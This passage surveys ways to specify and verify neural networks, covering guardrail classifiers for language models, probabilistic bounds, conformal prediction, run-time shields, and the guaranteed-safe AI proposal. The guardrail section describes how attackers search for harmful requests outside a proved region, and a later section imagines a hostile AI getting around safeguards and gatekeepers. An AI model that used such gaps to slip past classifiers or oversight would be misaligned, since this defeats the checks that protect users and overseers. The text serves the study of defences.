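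We could try the same with cats. A generator with inputs for breed, pose and lighting would give the specification

$$\text{for all } z \in Z: \quad f(G(z)) \ge 0.5.$$

This would cover many cats that have never existed, which no collection of photos can do. But the generator might draw a shapeless patch of fur for some inputs, and the specification would require the label "cat" for it. The generator might also be unable to draw a hairless cat or one asleep in a sink. A failure to prove the property could result from a flaw in the generator, and a successful proof would not cover the unusual cats, which are the ones a classifier is most likely to get wrong.

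The correct label also becomes uncertain as a generator's inputs change. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2022), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, altered these inputs step by step until a classifier was no longer sure of a digit. Some steps added noise, and others distorted the digit or hid part of it. The method keeps the same label throughout, but at some point a person might no longer recognise the digit. This does little harm in a search for weak spots, since people can look at the results, but a proof over a whole range of inputs would need a rule for when the image no longer shows the digit.

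### Boxes around a network's own features

Text is harder still, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, so there is no obvious small set of nearby sentences that all mean the same thing. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) therefore defined their set inside the network. They studied guardrail classifiers, which screen conversations with a language model and flag harmful ones. Developers normally test these classifiers by red-teaming, where people try to get harmful requests past them. This can show that particular attacks fail, but not that all others will.

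A guardrail classifier turns a text into a list of numbers, called its features, and the last layer turns the features into a score. The researchers fed 10,000 exchanges from a collection of toxic text through the network, recorded the features of each, and drew a box around all the resulting points. The specification requires every point in the box to score above the threshold for "harmful".

This is very easy to check because the last layer is a single weighted sum followed by a sigmoid. Interval bounding sets each feature to whichever of its limits gives the lower sum, then applies the sigmoid to get the lowest score in the box. This bound is exact because only one layer is involved.

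Suppose there are two features with weights 2 and −1, and the constant $b$ is 0. Two harmful prompts have the features (1, 0) and (3, 4), so both give a sum of 2 and a score of 0.88. The box around them also contains the corner (1, 4), where the sum is −2 and the score is 0.12. With a threshold of 0.5, this corner makes the specification false, though neither prompt is near it. Kezins and colleagues reduce this problem by rotating the box to fit the points. In this example, the rotated box shrinks to the line between the two prompts, where every point scores 0.88. But with thousands of points in many dimensions, even a well-fitted box contains a lot of empty space.

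They trained three classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They tried one large box and several smaller ones around clusters of similar prompts, each with two thresholds. The check found a counterexample in every configuration.

To see how well the boxes represent harmful text, the researchers also built them from 9,900 of the harmful exchanges and tested them on the remaining 100. For the Llama classifier, the single box contained only 23% of these, so even if the check had succeeded, the proof would not have covered the other 77%. Using several boxes raised the coverage to 28% at most. GPT-2's single box contained 83%, but it also contained many harmless exchanges. The Llama classifier itself flagged all 100 correctly and was the most accurate of the three, so a network can be good at recognising harmful text even when its features are very hard to enclose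 in a box.

The counterexamples are also hard to interpret. Each one is a list of features that nobody knows how to turn back into text, and there may be no prompt that produces it. Kezins and colleagues reply that real failures exist too, because some of the 10,000 exchanges scored far below the threshold. The lowest score from the Llama classifier was 0.003, with a threshold of 0.80. These scores are a good reason to distrust the classifiers, but they make the formal result for the single box less informative. A box that contains a known failure can't pass, so running the classifier on the 10,000 exchanges was enough to show that the box would fail.

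Even those failures depend on who decides what is harmful. In one published example, the prompt is a list of insults about women and the reply is a harmless, confused remark about news articles. The collection labels the exchange as harmful, but a filter meant to judge replies could reasonably let it through.

The researchers also replaced the boxes with bell-shaped clouds fitted to the points and calculated how much of each cloud scores above the threshold. At the threshold that best separated harmful from harmless text, the share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. These percentages describe the fitted clouds, which may differ considerably from real text. The Llama classifier, for instance, flagged all 100 new harmful exchanges, which would be extremely unlikely if its true rate were 80%.

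Feature-space specifications also conflict with the first premise, because the network under test helps to define the set. The proof covers only the last layer and assumes the features are correct. If the earlier layers give a harmful request the same features as a recipe for soup, no proof about the last layer can reveal the error.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) showed in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that image classifiers confuse inputs in this way. They built a reversible network that turns a photo into an equally long list of numbers, of which only 1,000 affect the class scores. They combined those 1,000 numbers from one photo with the remaining numbers from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting picture looked like the second photo but had exactly the same scores as the first. A search on a standard network produced similar pictures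 with nearly identical scores. A small region around the scores of a cat photo can therefore contain the scores of pictures of almost anything.

### When a partial specification is enough

Engineers may rarely need a complete definition, since they can prove the properties that matter most and leave the rest to testing. This works well when the requirement is a formula. For example, engineers can write down all the physical limits on a plan for the power grid, and none of them depends on what a picture shows. They still have to choose the inputs carefully. In the power benchmark that Kaulen and colleagues describe, demand varies around a known workable case, but the benchmark's proposers concede that the variations don't exactly match physical laws.

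The taxiing aircraft is an intermediate case. Its requirement, staying within ten metres of the centre line, is a formula about positions, and only the link between positions and pictures relies on a trained model. The controller can misjudge the aircraft's position in some pictures and still meet the requirement, as long as later steering corrects the error. Traffic signs are similar, because there are few official designs and the signs are flat. A specification could cover every design from a wide range of camera positions, and would mainly leave out things like dirt, stickers and shadows.

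Partial specifications achieve less for the cat classifier. Many properties we can write down, such as invariance to quarter turns or stability within a ball, only require certain pictures to get the same label as each other. Ignoring exact ties at the threshold, if a network with score $f(x)$ satisfies these properties, so does one with score $1 - f(x)$, which gives every picture the opposite label. Proving more of these properties therefore can't distinguish a perfect cat classifier from one that is always wrong. To do that, we need photos that people have labelled, and each labelled photo determines the answer only for pictures that the proved properties require to share its label.

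A partial specification is also weaker when an opponent chooses the inputs. A runway looks much the same from day to day, so a proof about typical views covers most of what the camera will see. An attacker trying to get past a guardrail classifier, however, will search for requests outside the proved region and needs to find only one. Kezins and colleagues note that their method gives no guarantee for kinds of harm missing from the collection, such as encouragement of self-harm. Adding examples of these would create new regions, but the attacker could still search outside them.

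## Guarantees that hold with a stated probability

Nobody can define the set of cat photos in pixels, but people can tell whether a photo shows a cat, and that is all a guarantee based on random sampling needs. For example, engineers could take random photos from the camera on a cat flap, ask people to label them, and count the classifier's mistakes. They don't need a definition in pixels, because the camera determines which pictures occur and how often.

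In exchange, the engineers give up the words "for all inputs". They can bound only the failure rate, the probability that the classifier mislabels a random photo from this camera. A failure rate below 1% is compatible with mislabelling every photo of one particular cat, if that cat rarely uses the flap. The sample might also happen to be easy, so the bound has a confidence level, often 95%. (Randomised smoothing also leaves a small probability of error, but there the computer adds the randomness itself, so the certificate doesn't depend on where the photos come from.)

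### Testing without a failure

If the failure rate is $p$, the probability that $n$ independent photos all get the right label is

$$(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}.$$

The right side is 5% when $pn = \ln 20$, which is about 3. So if $n$ photos produce no failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded surgeons of this rule because some were reporting complication rates of zero. For example, 300 operations without a death show only that the risk of death is below about 1%, with 95% confidence.

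To show with 95% confidence that a cat classifier fails less than once in a million photos, engineers need to test it on about three million photos without a failure. If it fails once in $n$ photos, the upper limit on its failure rate rises from about $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$, so they would need about 4.7 million photos. At five seconds per photo, labelling three million takes about 4,200 hours, and the labellers would have to make almost no mistakes.

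*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) gives the exact bound on the true error rate for any number of observed errors. For 38 errors in 100 trials, the true error rate lies between 30% and 47% with 90% confidence. Langford also warns against the common shortcut of fitting a bell curve to the results. If the classifier makes no errors in the trials, the fitted curve has no width, so the shortcut implies that the classifier is perfect.

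The bound requires independent photos, so ten frames of the same cat within one second don't count as ten. The engineers must also fix the classifier before they see its results on the test photos. If they test 20 classifiers and keep one that made no mistakes, its perfect score may be luck. To allow for this, they can divide the 5% by 20, which raises the limit from $3/n$ to about $6/n$.

### Learning-theory bounds

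Training also selects a classifier by its results, but from far more than 20 candidates. Probably approximately correct (PAC) bounds limit the gap between a network's true error rate and its error rate on a sample, even if the sample helped to select the network. In the simplest version, which Walker and Lomuscio (2024), in *Tightening the Evaluation of PAC Bounds Using Formal Verification Results*, take as their starting point, there are $M$ possible settings of the weights and $m$ photos. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

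$$\text{true error} \;\le\; \text{error on the sample} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(M/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

For a design with 60 million weights, $M$ can reach $2^{1.92 \text{ billion}}$. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training photos, the last term is about 22.8, so the bound on the error rate is at least 2,280%, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%. More refined versions, called PAC-Bayes bounds, apply to networks drawn at random from a distribution over the weights. They have given meaningful limits even for ImageNet, but Walker and Lomuscio still consider them too loose to predict much about a network's behaviour. If the photos played no part in choosing the network, $M$ is 1, and the formula is a slightly weaker form of the test-set bound.

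Walker and Lomuscio tighten the bound with results from a verifier. Suppose the verifier has proved that the network makes no errors in some region, and a random input falls in this region with probability $p_\Delta$. Errors can then occur only on the remaining share of inputs, $1 - p_\Delta$. For 1,000 test photos and 95% confidence, the last term is 3.9 percentage points without a verified region and 2.8 points with $p_\Delta = 0.9$. Their formula could be tighter, since it still gives 2.7 points when the region contains every input and the true gap is zero.

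A verified region could also reduce labelling. If it contained 90% of the photos, people would have to label only about 300,000 of the three million in the earlier test. But no such region is known for photos. The certified balls around a test set are so small that a new photo will almost never fall inside one. The method is more promising for networks with a few inputs, such as those for aircraft collision avoidance, where a verifier can cover much of the input range. Even there, someone has to estimate $p_\Delta$, which Walker and Lomuscio assume is known.

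### Conformal prediction

A test-set bound measures the failure rate of a finished classifier. With conformal prediction, engineers choose the failure rate first, and the system returns as many labels as it needs to achieve it. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure for an image classifier:

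1. Choose a miss rate $\alpha$ and set aside $n$ labelled photos that the network did not see in training. These are the calibration photos.
2. For each of them, compute $s = 1 - {}$the softmax score of the correct label. A high $s$ means that the classifier was badly wrong.
3. Sort these $n$ numbers and let the threshold $q$ be the one in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest and rounding the position up.
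4. For a new photo, return every label whose $s$ is at most $q$.

With 999 calibration photos and $\alpha = 0.1$, the position is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900. Suppose the 900th smallest number is 0.85. The system then returns every label with a softmax score of at least 0.15. If a new photo scores 0.70 for "cat", 0.20 for "fox" and 0.06 for "dog", the answer is the set {cat, fox}.

The coverage theorem guarantees that

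$$\Pr(\text{the set contains the correct label}) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee assumes that the calibration photos and the new photo are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent photos from the same camera meet this condition. To prove the guarantee, we compute $s$ for the correct label of the new photo and rank it among the other 999 numbers. Exchangeability makes each of the 1,000 ranks equally likely, apart from ties. The set contains the correct label if the rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 900/1,000, or 90%.

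This probability also averages over the choice of calibration photos. For a fixed set of about 1,000 photos, Angelopoulos and Bates find that coverage typically lies between 88% and 92%.

The theorem doesn't require a good classifier. It holds even for a network that scores every photo 0.98 for "cat" and 0.02 for "not cat". If half the calibration photos show cats, the threshold is 0.98 and the system always returns both labels, which satisfies the guarantee but is useless as an answer. If 95% of the photos show cats, the threshold is 0.02 and the system always returns "cat" alone, which is right for 95% of photos and wrong for every photo without a cat.

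### Coverage is an average

Coverage can also be low for one breed while the average stays at 90%. Suppose 5% of the photos show hairless cats, and the prediction sets for those photos contain the right label only 14% of the time. If the coverage for all other photos is 94%, the average is still 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none under 25.

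Engineers can prevent this for groups that they name in advance. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, proves that a separate threshold for each label guarantees the chosen coverage for each label. If the threshold for "cat" comes only from calibration photos of cats, then

$$\Pr(\text{the set contains “cat”} \mid \text{the photo shows a cat}) \ge 0.9.$$

This is probably the closest engineers can get to guaranteeing that every cat photo gets the label "cat" without defining a cat. With 999 cat photos, they can raise the figure to 99.9% by using the highest $s$ as the threshold. But the set may also contain other labels, and the guarantee is again an average, this time over cat photos.

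Vovk also proves that no useful method can guarantee 90% coverage for each individual photo without assumptions about the distribution. Any particular photo is so unlikely that the calibration set will almost certainly not contain it. The data would therefore look the same if the correct label for this one photo were "teapot". A method that works for every distribution must allow for that possibility, so it must include "teapot" at least 90% of the time. The same applies to every other label, so with 1,000 classes the average set has at least 900 labels. (Strictly, the theorem is about inputs with a probability of exactly zero. Digital photos have tiny positive probabilities, but no realistic calibration set is large enough for this to help.)

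Protecting only large groups hardly makes the problem easier. Suppose we want 90% coverage in every possible group that makes up at least 5% of the photos. A crude solution is to demand 99.5% coverage on average. The misses then make up at most 0.5% of all photos, so even if they all fell in the smallest group, they would be only a tenth of it. When the prediction is a number, Barber and colleagues proved that no method does essentially better than this crude solution, and this solution generally gives very wide ranges.

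A weaker guarantee for individual inputs is still possible. Colombo (2026) proves in *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* that when average coverage is $1-\alpha$, at least a share $1-\delta$ of inputs have coverage of at least $1-\alpha/\delta$. With 90% average coverage and $\delta = 0.2$, at most 20% of inputs have coverage below 50%, though the theorem doesn't identify which ones. If more than 20% had coverage that low, their misses alone would exceed the 10% allowed overall.

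Colombo also derives a stronger bound for cases where coverage varies little between inputs. On CIFAR-10 with a target of 95%, the estimated variance in coverage was 0.007. If that figure were exact, at least 90% of photos would have coverage of about 70% or more, whereas the simpler bound guarantees only 50%. The figure is rough, however, because coverage at each photo was estimated from a handful of similar photos. The prediction sets were also large, averaging 5.1 of the ten classes for the basic method.

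### Photos from a different source

If the owner moves the cat flap camera or the photos get darker in winter, the new photos are no longer exchangeable with the calibration photos. In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) measured how much coverage can fall. They calibrated classifiers for 80% coverage on ordinary images, then changed the appearance of the test images and added noise. The table gives the coverage, with the average number of labels per set in brackets.

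| Images | Noise strength | Original calibration | New calibration without labels | New calibration with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 75.9% (0.9) | 90.1% (1.5) | 80.2% (1.0) |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.5 | 30.0% (0.8) | 78.4% (4.8) | 80.0% (5.1) |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 75.4% (4.5) | 93.1% (15.2) | 79.6% (5.8) |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 23.9% (0.4) | 52.5% (2.3) | 80.3% (5.5) |

The last column shows that fresh labelled photos restore the guarantee but make the sets larger. The column before it shows the researchers' own method for new photos that nobody has labelled. It treats the classifier's answer as the correct label where the classifier is confident, and picks a random label elsewhere. Random labels tend to have a high $s$, which raises the threshold. The method works well in the second row, but it returns far too many labels for CIFAR-100 and falls well short of 80% for MNIST.

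The theorem behind it guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ minus two terms. The first is the classifier's average loss on the original photos, and the second is the size of the shift multiplied by a limit on how steeply the classifier's margin can change. If these terms were 0.15 and 0.20, the guarantee would fall from 80% to 45%.

Reweighting works if the engineers know exactly how the mixture of photos has changed. Suppose 10% of the calibration photos were taken at night, but 50% of the new ones were. When the system computes the threshold, it gives each night photo a weight of 50/10 = 5 and each day photo a weight of 50/90, or about 0.56. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) explains that this restores the guarantee if the weights are correct and the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed. Reweighting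 can't help with a kind of photo that is missing from the calibration set.

*Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) bounds the loss of coverage when the data distribution changes, using only the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. This distance is the largest difference in the probabilities they give to any event. If it is at most $\rho$, the guaranteed coverage falls by at most $\rho$. For example, if 5% of the photos start to come from a new camera, 90% coverage becomes at least 85%. But if all the photos become slightly noisier, the two distributions may hardly overlap, in which case the distance is close to 1 and the bound guarantees nothing.

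### Inputs that an attacker chooses

A low failure rate is little protection against an attacker, who can search for the one photo in a million that fails. Conformal sets can be made robust to small changes if the network has a known Lipschitz constant. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, use the fact that a change of length $\epsilon$ can raise the $s$ of the correct label by at most $L\epsilon$, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of $s$. The system therefore returns every label with

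$$s \le q + L\epsilon.$$

For example, with $q = 0.85$, $L = 2.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.02$, the threshold rises to 0.90. If the original photo's set would have contained the correct label, the altered photo's set does too, so average coverage stays at 90% or more under any attack within that distance.

On ImageNet, with $\epsilon = 0.02$ and a target of 90%, the sets contained an average of 111 of the 1,000 labels, and 97.4% of the sets included the correct label. A competing method based on random noise returned all 1,000 labels for every photo. It used 1,024 noisy copies and took 7.9 seconds per photo, compared with 0.012 seconds for the Lipschitz method. This is a large improvement, but 111 labels are still too many for most purposes, and the distance is tiny. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a Euclidean distance of 0.02 allows a change of about five grey levels in a single pixel value.

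Engineers who prefer small sets can keep the ordinary threshold and calculate how far an attack could reduce coverage. Massena and colleagues prove a bound on this reduction that holds for all distances at once. It requires an extra set of labelled photos, which avoids a mistake they found in an earlier theorem.

### Failures too rare to sample

Estimating a small failure rate takes even more trials than bounding it. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that a failure probability near $10^{-r}$ takes about $10^{r+2}$ runs to estimate with an error of 10%. A failure probability of one in a million would therefore take about 100 million runs.

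Multilevel splitting reduces this number by approaching the failure in stages. The computer draws random inputs, scores how close each comes to causing a failure, and keeps those above a threshold. It copies these, changes the copies at random without letting them fall below the threshold, and repeats with a higher threshold. The estimate is the product of the fractions that pass each stage. If 10% pass each of six stages, the estimate is $0.1^6$, or one in a million, although no stage involves an event rarer than one in ten.

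Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, adapted this method to language models with one to four layers. They estimated the probability that a model ranks a given token highest for a random input text, where that probability was between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. Earlier methods that search through texts often find no failures and return zero, which could give engineers false confidence. Their method instead varies the numbers inside the network, which can change gradually. It was often more accurate than the best alternative when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates counted much more.

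These results are estimates, not upper limits. Splitting is unbiased in the ideal case, but Parulekar and Liu draw the internal numbers from a fitted distribution, which can bias the result if it differs from the real one. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) studies a case where the distribution is known, because the randomness comes from the model's choice of words. It estimates the probability of a rare failure for one fixed input, so each input needs its own estimate.

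For image classifiers, splitting works well with random noise around a given photo, because we can write down the distribution of the noise. Using splitting to estimate how often a classifier misses real cats would require an image generator that can produce slightly different cat photos at every stage, each with the same probability that the camera would produce it.

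## Guarantees for whole systems and the dispute over provable safety

A network's output matters because something acts on it, such as the lock of a cat flap or the brakes of a car. Engineers can therefore sometimes prove a useful property of the whole system without proving that the network is right. For example, a light beam across a cat flap can stop the door from closing whenever something interrupts it. As long as the beam works, the door never closes on an animal, whatever score the classifier returns, although the beam can't distinguish cats from other animals.

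### Blocking unsafe actions at run time

A shield is a simple program that checks each command from a network before the machine carries it out, and replaces unsafe commands with a safe backup. It has to look further ahead than the next moment, because a crash can become unavoidable before it happens. For example, a car that is 10 metres from a wall and heading towards it at 20 metres per second will crash whatever command it receives.

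Let $d$ be the distance to the wall, $v$ the speed and $b$ the strongest possible braking. The stopping distance is $v^2/(2b)$, so the car can still stop in time if

$$m = d - \frac{v^2}{2b} \ge 0.$$

The shield calculates what $m$ would be after the next command. If the result is zero or more, the shield lets the command through, and otherwise it brakes fully. Full braking leaves $m$ unchanged, because the car's stopping distance shrinks by exactly the distance it covers. So if $m$ starts at zero or above, it never becomes negative, and the car never hits the wall.

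Suppose $b$ is 8 metres per second squared, and the car is 40 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres per second. Its stopping distance is 25 metres, so $m = 15$. Half a second more at this speed uses up 10 metres and leaves $m = 5$, which the shield allows. A further half second would make $m = -5$, so the shield brakes, and the car stops 5 metres from the wall.

The proof holds for every setting of the weights, but it relies on correct values of $d$ and $b$. On a wet road with $b = 5$, the same car needs 40 metres to stop. A shield still set to $b = 8$ starts braking at 30 metres, and the car hits the wall at 10 metres per second. If a second network estimates $d$ from camera images, the guarantee also depends on that network's accuracy.

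Some machines have no backup as simple as braking. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a mine-inspection drone that has to retrace its path and land if it loses its signal. It also describes a robotic arm for catching space debris, with 20 formal requirements and a run-time monitor, a program that checks whether the system is meeting them. The monitor detected faults the researchers deliberately introduced, but some requirements that seemed satisfied in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware.

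### Following a controller around the loop

Without a shield, engineers have to prove that the network's own commands keep the machine safe. They start with a set of possible states, such as a range of positions and speeds. A verifier bounds the commands that the network can give in those states, and a model of the machine bounds the states that those commands can lead to. The next round starts from this new set of states.

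Errors can grow quickly in this loop. Suppose a car is up to 1 metre from the centre of its lane, and at each step the controller corrects half the error. If $x$ is the car's position, the correction is $u = -0.5x$ and the new position is $x + u$. Interval arithmetic puts $x$ between −1 and 1 and $u$ between −0.5 and 0.5, so it puts the new position between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps the bound is almost 58 metres, although the car is within a millimetre of the centre. As with a single network, the remedy is to keep track of how $u$ depends on $x$.

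A yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, compares tools for such proofs without ranking them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) gives the results of four tools on 12 problems. The controllers have at most 1,000 neurons, five hidden layers, 12 inputs and six outputs, which makes them far smaller than the largest image classifiers that verifiers can handle as standalone networks. The table shows some of the results.

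| Problem | Hidden layers of the controller | Time covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 5 s | proved by all four tools in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Vehicle reaching a target | 1 layer of 500 | 10 s | proved by three tools in 7 to 11 s |
| Drone holding its height | 3 layers of 64 | 5 s | proved by two tools, in 33 s and 58 minutes |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, standard training | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | proved by two tools, in 135 s and 412 s |
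| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 2 layers of 64 | 6 s | proved by all four tools in 2 to 33 s |
| Spacecraft docking | 2 layers of 256 | 40 s | not proved by any tool |

The two rows for the robot show that training can make a closed-loop proof much easier. The robust controller was trained on sets of states rather than single states, and the tool CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the standard controller.

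In the docking problem, the spacecraft must obey a speed limit that rises with its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failures to this curved limit, since the spacecraft and its controller are fairly simple. CORA's bounds grew uncontrollably, although its simulations looked stable. Another tool, JuliaReach, completed a proof after halving the range of starting velocities.

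Shrinking the starting set in this way can leave most of the original set outside the proof. For the drone, JuliaReach found a proof only when each of the six starting ranges was cut to a hundredth of its intended width, which leaves one part in $10^{12}$ of the original volume.

Other results depend on details outside the network, so a proof about the network alone can't settle them. One controller has to swing a pendulum into a certain range of angles within half a second. Three tools proved that it succeeds when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, can only model continuous updates, and it showed that the same network fails with them.

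In a problem about avoiding aircraft collisions, the specification covers every acceleration that a pilot might choose in response to the system's advice. The tools checked only pilots who always pick the middle option or always pick the one that brings the aircraft closest together. For the second kind of pilot, two tools proved safety for one of four starting climb rates and found collisions or near misses for the other three. That proof doesn't cover a pilot whose choice varies from second to second.

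The tools solved nearly the same problems as in 2025, though JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. These proofs assume that the machine's equations are correct. When the controller takes camera images as input, as in the taxiing aircraft studied by Katz, Corso and colleagues, the proof also needs a model of those images.

### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend this approach to the most capable AI systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) sets out the general plan, which has three components: a world model that describes how actions affect the world, a safety specification that describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification in the world model. The shielded car is a small example. Its world model is the formula for the stopping distance, its specification is "never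 hit the wall", and its proof is the argument that $m$ stays at zero or above.

For uncertain outcomes, the specification can limit the added risk. If $\pi$ is the AI's way of acting, $W$ the world model and $\delta$ a small number, one such condition is

$$\Pr_W(\text{harm} \mid \pi) - \Pr_W(\text{harm} \mid \text{do nothing}) \le \delta.$$

The physicist Max Tegmark argues for this approach in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, based on a paper he wrote with the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. A superintelligent opponent might get around ordinary safeguards, but it can't break the laws of physics, so Tegmark wants proofs that certain harms are physically impossible. A person would write the specification, and a powerful AI would produce a tool and a proof that the tool meets the specification. Nobody would have to trust the AI or understand the proof, because checking a proof is much easier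 than finding one. A complete proof checker can be as short as 350 lines of code.

Tegmark also suggests that engineers could get around the difficulty of proving things about large networks by training a network, extracting the method it has learned, and rewriting that method as an ordinary program. In a small demonstration, a network learned to add binary numbers, an automatic system turned what it had learned into a Python program, and a proof tool confirmed that the program adds all numbers correctly. The proof covers the program, not the original network, and it relied on the exact definition of addition.

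### Objections and replies

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, objects to these plans in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The first objection is that even a small language model, with a few billion weights, is far too large for verifiers to prove anything useful about it. This is a strong argument against relying on proofs about the weights, but it doesn't apply to a shield, because the proof for a shield doesn't involve them.

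Hatfield-Dodds also argues that the three-part plan moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the real world. Tegmark and Omohundro proposed that machines for making DNA should have to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, because biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does.

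Other critics extend this argument. Even a perfect theory of the body would need measurements of particular bodies before it could predict what a virus would do to them, and nobody can collect such data in enough detail. Social harms are even harder to rule out by proof. A genuine photo can mislead people when it appears out of context, so a proof that a chatbot never misleads anyone would need a model of its readers and of everything they might do with its answers. The proofs engineers rely on today cover much narrower properties, such as the absence of certain bugs in a spacecraft's software, and can't show that the spacecraft will land safely.

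Supporters reply that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify, so nobody needs to verify arbitrary ones. Physicists know the basic laws that govern everyday matter, and each branch of engineering has reliable models built on them. Many useful properties are also narrow. A proof might show that a DNA machine can't make any sequence on a list of known pathogens, that nobody can use it without the right password, or that a chip never leaks a secret key. Supporters expect AI to produce such proofs easily, and they expect the proofs to become more necessary as attackers use AI too.

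This answers the objection that the whole programme is impossible, but gives up much of the original ambition. A machine that blocks every sequence on a list may still make a dangerous one that nobody has listed. Similarly, we can prove that a program meets its specification, but proving that it never harms any other computer on the internet would require a model of all those computers, including their undiscovered bugs. A hostile AI might also avoid protected systems and build its own equipment elsewhere.

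Hatfield-Dodds supports using AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace other safety work. Machine learning will probably remain better at some tasks, so people will keep using systems without proofs. A verified tool that only gives advice can also become an agent if someone writes a short loop that queries it for the next step and carries that step out.

### The Safeguarded AI programme

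The largest publicly funded test of these ideas is probably Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by ARIA, the British government's agency for ambitious research. Its first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could control systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its proposals against a specification.

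ARIA has since changed its plans twice. In November 2025 it cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI systems. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably gain the necessary skills anyway. The £18 million for that work went to tools for writing and checking proofs.

The second change moved the applications from physical systems to cybersecurity. ARIA dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications but let existing projects finish. Dalrymple, who had led the programme, became its technical adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as director. In the new plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. It runs until the end of 2027.

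According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, eight cybersecurity projects are sharing £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. An earlier American programme provides a good precedent. Its verified software components withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, even on a helicopter with people on board. The main obstacle was the effort of writing proofs, which grew too quickly with the size of the system.

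The new direction fits the critics' view that proofs work best for narrow properties of software. But it doesn't show that the original plan was impossible, since ARIA's stated reasons for the change were the speed of AI progress and the lack of international agreement. Ammann still hopes to return to physical systems, using a main controller, a run-time monitor and a backup controller, with a proof that covers all three together.

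### When proofs become cheap

Tegmark's prediction that AI would transform the search for proofs has held up well. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus and had been open since 1991. The Chinese technology site IT之家, citing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (2026) that the proof appeared on 18 October and that a version in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, followed the next day. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that finding solutions to ten open problems cost about $2,000 in total, and that the model then wrote a Lean proof for each.

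Another of OpenAI's October results disproves the exponential time hypothesis, which says that solving 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. Verifying ReLU networks is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT, so the result removes one reason to think that verification must take exponential time in the worst case. It doesn't settle whether P = NP, and turning it into faster practical methods will take more research.

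For local smoothing, the models started with an exact statement that mathematicians had agreed on for 35 years. Making proofs easier to produce doesn't provide an equally exact statement of what counts as a cat photo, or of what it means for a plan to harm no one. Ammann similarly argues that as machines take over writing and checking proofs, people have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so these need the most careful review.

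Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) describes a study of OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen found that the computer-checked Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, a reader who relied on the paper to learn what the computer had checked would have been mistaken. With a safety proof, a similar mismatch could mean that the computer had checked the wrong property.

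### Shorter proofs from understanding a network

Proofs that are easy to produce may still be too long if they treat a network as a mass of unrelated numbers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) tried to shorten proofs by first working out how a network does its task. They studied small transformers that pick the largest number in a short list. A list of four numbers, each with 64 possible values, can take about 16.8 million forms, and running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy. A shorter proof might show that the network attends most to the largest number and then copies it, and bound how much anything else could affect the answer.

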